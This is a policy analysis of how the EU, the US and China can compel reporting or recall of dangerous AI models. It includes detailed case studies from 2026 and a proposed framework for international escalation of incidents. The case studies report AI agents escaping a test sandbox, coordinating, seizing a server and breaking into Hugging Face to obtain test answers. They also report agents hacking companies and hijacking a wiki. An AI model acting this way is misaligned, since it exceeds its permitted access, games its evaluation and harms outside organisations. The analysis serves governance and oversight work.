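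The United States has taken no part in the negotiations since leaving WHO. NPR reported that it is making its own deals with individual countries, and that some of these deals exchange health aid for pathogen data. A country that needs money for its clinics now may find such a deal more useful than a share of future vaccines under a treaty that does not yet exist. But each such deal gives American researchers another route to the data and weakens the other countries' bargaining position in the Geneva negotiations.

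## Who can restrict a dangerous AI model today, and how fast

No international body can order a developer to withdraw an AI model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it within the EU. In an emergency it could probably act within a week, but its normal procedure would take about three months. California requires faster reports than the EU in the most urgent cases, but its reporting law gives officials no power to shut a model down. Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service, although China's emergency guide for such services is only advice. None of these authorities can retrieve model weights that people have already copied.

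### Who must report, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and protect the weights from theft. *Article 55* also requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises them.

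The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets deadlines, in days, for the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it has not accepted the Code's deadlines, but it must still report without undue delay.

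California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
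- a catastrophic risk comes true, such as a biological attack or an unsupervised AI cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

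If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

China's shortest deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. These rules apply to AI companies as operators of computer networks, so they would cover a break-in at a developer but not necessarily a model that gives dangerous advice.

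| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
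| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Larger cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

The European deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, according to the Code's text on the Future of Life Institute's website. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital network on 1 March, and the developer learns of its model's part on 20 March. It then has until 25 March to report, more than three weeks after the attack. A developer that avoids looking for misuse could take even longer. To counter this, the Code has signatories check police reports, the press and incident databases, and help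 outsiders to report incidents. Signatories must also report if they reasonably suspect that their model was involved.

The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and what the developer is doing about it. It must also include any action the developer recommends to the authorities, which could save them time. The analysis of causes can come later. Developers must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

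### Duties that begin only after harm

Most of these reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death or a disrupted power grid, so the Code's deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days apply only after damage has occurred. Three of California's four kinds of incident also require harm. California's 24-hour deadline concerns imminent risk, but it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident.

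If a developer discovers that its published model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the AI Act requires it to reduce the risk, and a signatory of the Code may also have to revise its safety report on the model. But the developer has no serious incident to report until someone is hurt. By contrast, WHO's rules require a government to report an outbreak that is unusual and likely to spread abroad, even if nobody has died.

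The two systems also treat stolen weights differently. The Code requires a developer to report a theft within five days of learning of it, even if no one has used the weights. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time the thief may have made many copies. But the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act does not list theft or a cybersecurity breach among serious incidents, so a company could argue that it owes no report until the stolen model does damage.

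The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It does not require developers to report near misses separately. Near misses appear only as an example of the patterns a developer might describe when reporting an actual incident, and the developer can leave them out of the first report.

Some duties start earlier. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that they will. California makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. These duties help officials prepare but do not alert them to a particular danger.

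### Thirty-one votes for an alert

The EU has one warning mechanism that can be used before a model causes harm. The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel has 60 members and first met shortly before enforcement of the Act's rules on AI models began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

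The procedure for issuing an alert is slow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires support from a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. Any member can start preparing an alert, but the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. If the panel needs information from the developer, a third of the members must back the request, and the AI Office may take two weeks to decide whether to forward it.

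Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two more weeks to process it. The Office can ask for further information, and the two weeks do not run until that information arrives. It may then open an investigation or close the alert without acting. The panel's rules can allow voting by silence, where a proposal passes unless enough members object by a set time. That would speed up the panel's vote but would not shorten the two weeks that follow. A shorter limit for alerts marked urgent, perhaps 48 hours, would be an easy improvement.

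The AI Office can also act without an alert, based on its own findings or on reports from whistleblowers and companies that use a model.

### The steps to a recall

The European Commission has the strongest power. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Broadly, withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it also takes it away from those who already have it. These measures are worded as requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

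In an ordinary case, the European Commission would start by gathering evidence. *Article 91* lets it demand documents and set the deadline for each request. *Article 92* lets it test the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before each of these steps, but it doesn't have to.

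The developer also has a right to be heard, which the AI Act borrows from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on product safety checks. The regulation gives companies at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

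The table estimates how long an order would take. The law sets only the two-week limit for handling an alert and the minimum of ten working days for the hearing. The other figures are guesses about how fast a well-prepared office could work.

| Step | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Panel drafts an alert and votes | 1 week | Skipped |
| AI Office processes the alert | Up to 2 weeks | Skipped |
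| Developer answers questions | 2 weeks | 2 to 3 days, together with testing |
| AI Office consults the Board and tests the model | 4 weeks | Basic checks only |
| Developer exercises its right to be heard | At least 10 working days | After the order |
| Commission drafts and adopts the order | 1 week | 1 to 3 days |
| **Total** | **About 12 weeks** | **3 to 6 days** |

Testing is the step whose length is least certain. Officials might confirm a simple flaw in an afternoon, but measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon could take months. Holidays could also stretch a ten-day hearing that starts just before Christmas to more than three weeks.

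The urgent estimate assumes that the law lets the Commission restrict or recall a model without evaluating it first. Article 93 mentions a prior evaluation only for measures that reduce a risk, so on this reading the Commission could act on good evidence from elsewhere, such as a university laboratory. A developer would probably challenge the order in court and argue that the Commission should have tested the model first. The order would normally stay in force during the lawsuit, but a judge could suspend it.

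The rules of July 2026 give the Commission a second fast route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. But if a model turns out to be dangerous even though its developer followed every rule, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

These interim measures have no fixed end or review date, unlike the EU's emergency framework for medical supplies, which lapses after six months. A developer could also challenge their legal basis, because the Commission adopted them under a power to lay down detailed procedures, and a ban on sales is arguably much more than a procedure.

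If a developer refuses to obey, the Commission cannot switch off its servers. It can fine the developer, but must first send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

### What changed in August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office still prefers talks with developers, its "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

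The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

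Euronews also asked whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue over whether an agent that has escaped its test environment is still part of the test. Even if the Act applied, a recall would not make sense for a model the developer has never offered to customers, so the Commission might have no suitable order to give.

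The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act from July 2026, did not change these powers, including the power to recall a general-purpose model. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. A separate transition period matters more here, because it gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into line with the Act.

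Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Soares reported in July that the office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants to add 38 employees, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI advised the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible for routine supervision, but an emergency could come from a small company that nobody has been watching. The AI Act also does not require the office to have anyone on call at night, whereas every government must keep a contact point for WHO.

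### American reports and kill switches

SB 53 requires large developers to report incidents to California but does not give the state power to stop a model. If a developer fails to report an incident, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading AI company. The state may share incident reports with the federal government and its own agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments, so Kenya or Brazil might not be warned about a model in use there.

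An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, US lawmakers again proposed requiring developers to build in a "kill switch", Soares reported. As of November 2026, emergency shutdown powers were still only proposals in both California and Congress.

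The power to shut down a dangerous AI model requires both a kill switch and a law that specifies who can order its use. Without such a law, a developer could refuse to shut down its model. Even SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have covered only copies that the developer controlled.

The federal government needed no new law to force Anthropic to take its latest models offline. It used export controls, which officials can impose quickly on a single company. But these controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, not to protect everyone from a dangerous model, and they generally do not cover technology that is already public, such as published model weights.

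State laws may also not last. A December 2025 executive order opposes state regulation, though Zhang and colleagues note that overriding state laws would generally take an act of Congress. If Congress overrode them without creating a federal reporting requirement, officials would know less about AI incidents than they do now.

### China's four phases

China treats an AI emergency much like other disasters. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, as Zhang and colleagues recount, a new national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This spares officials from having to invent a chain of command for AI after a crisis has begun.

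In September 2025 TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued a non-binding emergency guide for generative AI services. It applies the four phases to AI and sorts incidents, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. It recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, prepare for incidents and review their response afterwards.

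China's binding powers come from rules on public AI services that took effect in August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and they can have a foreign service blocked. The rules set no deadline for regulators' decisions. They also don't cover models that a company or institute uses only internally, so China has a gap similar to the EU's for models still in testing.

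Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities and to make developers commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model crosses a threshold. They compare this to making buildings fire-resistant rather than adding fire escapes. Prevention is the right priority for open-weight models, but officials would still lack guidance on what to do about a foreign model that had never undergone a Chinese test.

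### Models released abroad and copied weights

Suppose a small company outside the EU, the United States and China publishes the weights of a model, and a university in Lisbon finds that the model gives effective help with biological weapons. Nobody has been hurt, so the company has no serious incident to report. The university can warn the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel. If the company offers the model in the EU, the Commission can order the company to stop, because the AI Act applies to foreign developers too. But a company with no staff or money in Europe might ignore the order and any fine.

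Article 93 does not apply to websites that host copies, firms that rent out servers or people who have downloaded the model, so copies could stay in use even if the company obeys. The EU's Digital Services Act lets authorities order websites to act against illegal content, but it is unclear whether a file of weights would count. China could tell its internet companies to block the download page, which would slow new downloads only in China.

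An order to restrict a model may have no effect outside the jurisdiction that issued it, even if the model runs only on its developer's servers. An American company could comply with a European order by blocking users in the EU while continuing to serve everyone else.

The Commission must keep EU member states informed of its measures, but the AI Act does not oblige it to warn countries outside the EU. Many governments would struggle to receive or pass on such a warning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it examined (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response, cross-border information exchange and joint exercises.

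## The AI incidents of 2026 and a proposed test for international alarm

Two events in 2026 showed how governments learn about dangerous AI models. In April, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Each company largely decided for itself which authorities to tell first, and most governments found out when the public did. Researchers have proposed a test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried it on ten earlier cases.

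### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic had never run such a check before, according to its *System Card* (2026). In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers value such flaws because nobody has fixed them yet.

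On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would limit the model to selected organisations, which would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations but did not name them.

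Limiting access made sense at first. Each additional user made a leak more likely, and the partners maintain software used all over the world, so their repairs also protected countries without access. But a ministry in Nairobi or Lisbon could not test its own systems with the model or check Anthropic's description of it. Limiting access was also voluntary, as Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, did not require it. A competitor with a similar model might have released it publicly.

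Anthropic informed American authorities first, briefing senior federal officials and consulting the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, before the announcement, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the Yale law blog Notice & Comment. Government organisations also tested the model, though Anthropic did not specify which ones.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of five large American banks in person. Many bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, which made them easier to gather, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed on television that Bessent and Powell had met with the bank heads, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank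 CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

The meeting left no written record. Ovais Rehman Shah, who wrote the Notice & Comment article, points out that a bank attacked later could not show what the officials had told it to do. He wants regulators to decide in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend, and to send every participant a written summary.

Britain's AI Security Institute also responded quickly, publishing its own test results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated attacks with many steps. The institute had measured such skills since 2023, so it had tests ready and did not need to rely on Anthropic's claims.

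### Five months to reach the EU's cybersecurity agency

The European Union had no such head start. By 11 May the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to the model, Reuters reported. That month, thirty members of the European Parliament asked for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the Commission's new powers over AI models began in August, it would make sure it got access if it needed it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Around the end of May, Anthropic offered to let ENISA join its programme (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)).

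Then, on 12 June, the American government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but considered this too minor to justify a recall.

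The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners. The French AI and Digital Council complained in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that users outside the United States had lost access without notice. On 1 July the Commission said that ENISA still could not use Anthropic's model, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

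ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the April announcement. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release on 3 September. The Commission could by then demand access under the AI Act, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that it has not said whether this power led Anthropic to give access. No one has said which version of Mythos 5 the agency received either, and different safeguards could change the results.

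When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually take over such work. Such a body could grant early access based on need rather than nationality or commercial ties. But the June order showed that the body could not promise access to an American model if the American government objected.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

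In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents got out of a sealed test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model OpenAI sells, also took part.

The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI later published and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

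| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | Noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and getting online without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff | Investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Found that agents had taken over an internal server, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed hacking tests |
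| 8 July | The agents | Got onto the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received another alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | Compared evidence and found the connection |
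| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the research model |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of source code and obtained passwords and similar credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and told the public within three days of the agents' last known activity there.

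OpenAI recognised its own agents a week later, more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June. Its staff had most of the warning signs by 5 July. They repaired the server, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that agents had been coordinating. As with the negative Ebola test in Bunia, people had looked in the right place but drawn the wrong conclusion. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

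OpenAI has since set up monitoring that can page staff at any hour. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate itself, already knowing what to look for.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with the help of commercial AI models, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A public body investigating an attack would face the same refusals unless it had arranged suitable access beforehand.

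### Which authorities heard about it

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, but did not name the agencies. A Commission official confirmed on 31 July that OpenAI had told the European Commission before it told the public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). But in OpenAI's technical report, the section on the company's response does not mention any authority.

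It is unclear when the American government learned that OpenAI was responsible. On 23 July the FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. The White House was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Alabama later opened an investigation, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recorded in August in *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

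There is no public sign that any government warned others before 21 July. After that, anyone could read OpenAI's account. The OECD's public AI incident monitor also has an entry dated 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but its summary is AI-generated and the OECD does not endorse it. A government could learn from these pages what had happened, but they gave it no way to question OpenAI or inspect the model.

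Other developers ran similar tests, so they stood to benefit most from an early warning. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Was OpenAI obliged to report it?

OpenAI may not have been required to report the break-in to anyone in the United States. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the break-in with the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the only kind of incident that could apply was one in which a model deceives its developer, and that kind has several conditions.

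The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means without trying to hide it. The law also exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but that exemption probably does not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED said flatly that California's law did not require a report, but Arnold and Llerena are right to leave the question open.

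Their main objection is that officials often need a report to find out whether these conditions hold. They propose a broader duty, under which a company would send a short first notice and then give details once it has dealt with the emergency. They also note that the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement with it. Such agreements could give American or British officials access to a report that a company had sent only to the EU.

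In the EU, the duty to report applies to models on the market, so OpenAI could argue that its research model was exempt. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did file an EU report about a separate episode, in which its agents took over an abandoned German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts on it. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not say when it received the report. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied.

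### Eight criteria for an international response

With better reporting, officials would still have to decide which reports matter abroad. Gomez, Harré and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). They collected 27 possible factors from AI laws, incident databases and emergency rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria that assessors apply in order.

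1. **AI causation.** Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as many exclude military AI?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
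5. **Harm.** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. **Irreversible harm across borders.** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss.** Did people narrowly avert an incident that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The test has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate their response. It applies if any condition in the third criterion holds, or if harm of at least level 4 also requires international containment. "Alert" means that governments should share information or help a country that lacks the capacity to respond. It applies to near misses and to less severe incidents that matter abroad. Assessors discard everything else.

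Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate ground for escalation, but they leave it out of their rule for sorting incidents. Assessors would need to know whether irreversible harm alone is enough to escalate an incident.

Only the third criterion triggers escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. It follows WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report. The researchers argue that such early triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

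Suppose a developer finds that a user has obtained working instructions for a nerve agent. The developer can't see whether the user is making it. The police might be able to find out, but they don't know about the conversation. If both wait for the first victim, it will be too late to prevent the attack. Under the framework, the developer's finding is enough to escalate.

### Ten incidents, three outcomes

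The researchers then tested the framework on ten incidents, chosen to cover the main risks in the EU's Code of Practice and some newer ones. For each incident, they asked whether the framework would have led to escalation, at which criterion, and based on what evidence from the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data was available, to see when the outcome would change.

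| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked spies using Anthropic's Claude Code against several countries; sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work |
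| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Gomez and colleagues found that the framework worked reliably for incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and an identifiable role for AI. Their main example is the espionage campaign, which they say triggered immediate escalation. But hacking is not among the conditions in the third criterion, so assessors would have to count the campaign as a loss of control or find another basis for escalating it.

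The framework struggled with harms that are small individually but large in total. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Judged one by one, these images might not reach level 4, but the pattern criterion let the researchers judge them together. They also judged cases of psychological harm together, where one can rarely show that a particular conversation caused a breakdown.

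Strictly applied, the framework would not have escalated either case. Neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, because the severity scale has no good measure for distress or loss of dignity. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine scores. The researchers apparently escalated both because they judged the combined harm severe, which is reasonable but leaves the outcome to the assessors' discretion.

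The near-miss criterion worked better. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database within three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was only level 2 or 3, but criminals could have caused level 4 or 5, so an alert was right.

The ricin case is more troubling. Assessors discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. They may have been right, but the order of the criteria is risky. AI's role is hardest to prove in the first days, and assessors who must settle it first may never reach the question about weapons. The framework would be safer if a credible suspicion of AI involvement were enough to continue the assessment.

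Missing data was also a problem. One developer cannot see whether a competitor's models are causing the same harm, so finding a pattern may require several companies to share data. Even sharing data would not have exposed the Russian campaigns, which intelligence services, journalists and outside auditors pieced together from other evidence. For most kinds of incident, though, the developer sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it, which the researchers regard as an argument for mandatory reporting.

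The test covered only ten cases, and the framework's designers judged the results themselves. They had no independent set of correct answers, and they admit that other assessors might have decided differently. An exercise with officials from several countries would be a better test, especially if each team decided before seeing the others' choices.

### Four faults in current laws

The test led Gomez and colleagues to four criticisms of existing rules, mainly the AI Act and California's SB 53. The first, a familiar one, is that most reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred.

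Second, the laws treat each incident separately. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. AI laws have no such rule, so a developer could treat thousands of similar small harms as separate events, each too minor to report.

The third fault is that some legal thresholds are hard to apply. The AI Act requires reports of infringements of fundamental rights law, but an engineer looking at usage data cannot easily tell when one has occurred. California's numerical limits for a catastrophe are clear but very high. The financial rules set several thresholds that are measurable but lower, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting over 24 hours.

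Finally, the laws are written for incidents that have a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The alarm would never stop if this counted as one incident, but nobody would have to respond if it didn't. The researchers suggest setting a normal level and raising the alarm when the figure exceeds an agreed tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses.

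Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent of them normally show such signs, and regulators set the tolerance at 0.09 per cent. A rise to 0.1 per cent would mean 210,000 more people showing the signs, and the developer would have to report it even if no single conversation stood out. But this works only if companies define and measure the signs in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish occasional studies and measure different things, and there are too few recorded incidents to establish what is normal.

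The researchers conclude that a trigger depends on agreed definitions, and that both depend on data someone holds. But governments should not wait for all of this before acting. A rule on stolen weights needs much less preparation than one on psychological harm.

### Applying the criteria to the July break-in

Gomez and colleagues assessed laws as they stood in April 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in is not among their ten cases. The answers in the table are this reference's own, based on what the companies have published since.

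| Criterion | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Yes | High |
| 2. Scope | Included, unless the rules exempt tests of unreleased models | Medium |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Yes, if the escape counts as a loss of control | Low |
| 4. Pattern | Yes, with OpenAI's earlier incidents and perhaps Anthropic's | Medium |
| 5. Harm | A security breach, probably below level 4 | Medium |
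| 6. Spread across borders | Probably no need for international containment | Medium |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | Probably none | Medium |
| 8. Near miss | Yes | High |

The first answer was available by 16 July, when Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was. Assessors could therefore have started four days before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI.

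The second answer depends on which exemptions an international body adopts. The framework leaves these to existing rules. If assessors applied the AI Act's exemption for testing before release, they would discard the incident before considering how serious it was.

The outcome depends mainly on the third criterion. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked another company without OpenAI knowing what they were doing, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI could still stop them, and began to do so within six hours of the alert on 19 July, so the condition was not met if losing control means being unable to switch a model off. The stress test does not settle which meaning applies, because the espionage campaign led to escalation, while the agent that attacked a programmer, listed as a loss-of-control case, led only to an alert.

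Under the narrower meaning, the incident would probably still lead to an alert. The damage was limited, and the two companies contained it without help from governments. But other developers could have the same weakness, as Anthropic's disclosure soon confirmed. Judging the incidents together might raise the severity, but the framework would need a time limit and a way to decide whether two companies' failures shared a cause.

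The timing matters more than the choice between these outcomes. If OpenAI had had to report near misses within 24 hours, the server takeover it found on 5 July could have led to an alert on 6 July, five days before agents first obtained Hugging Face's secrets. OpenAI would have had to recognise that the takeover was reportable, and someone would have had to persuade it not to resume testing the next day. An alert on 21 July could have helped only other companies.

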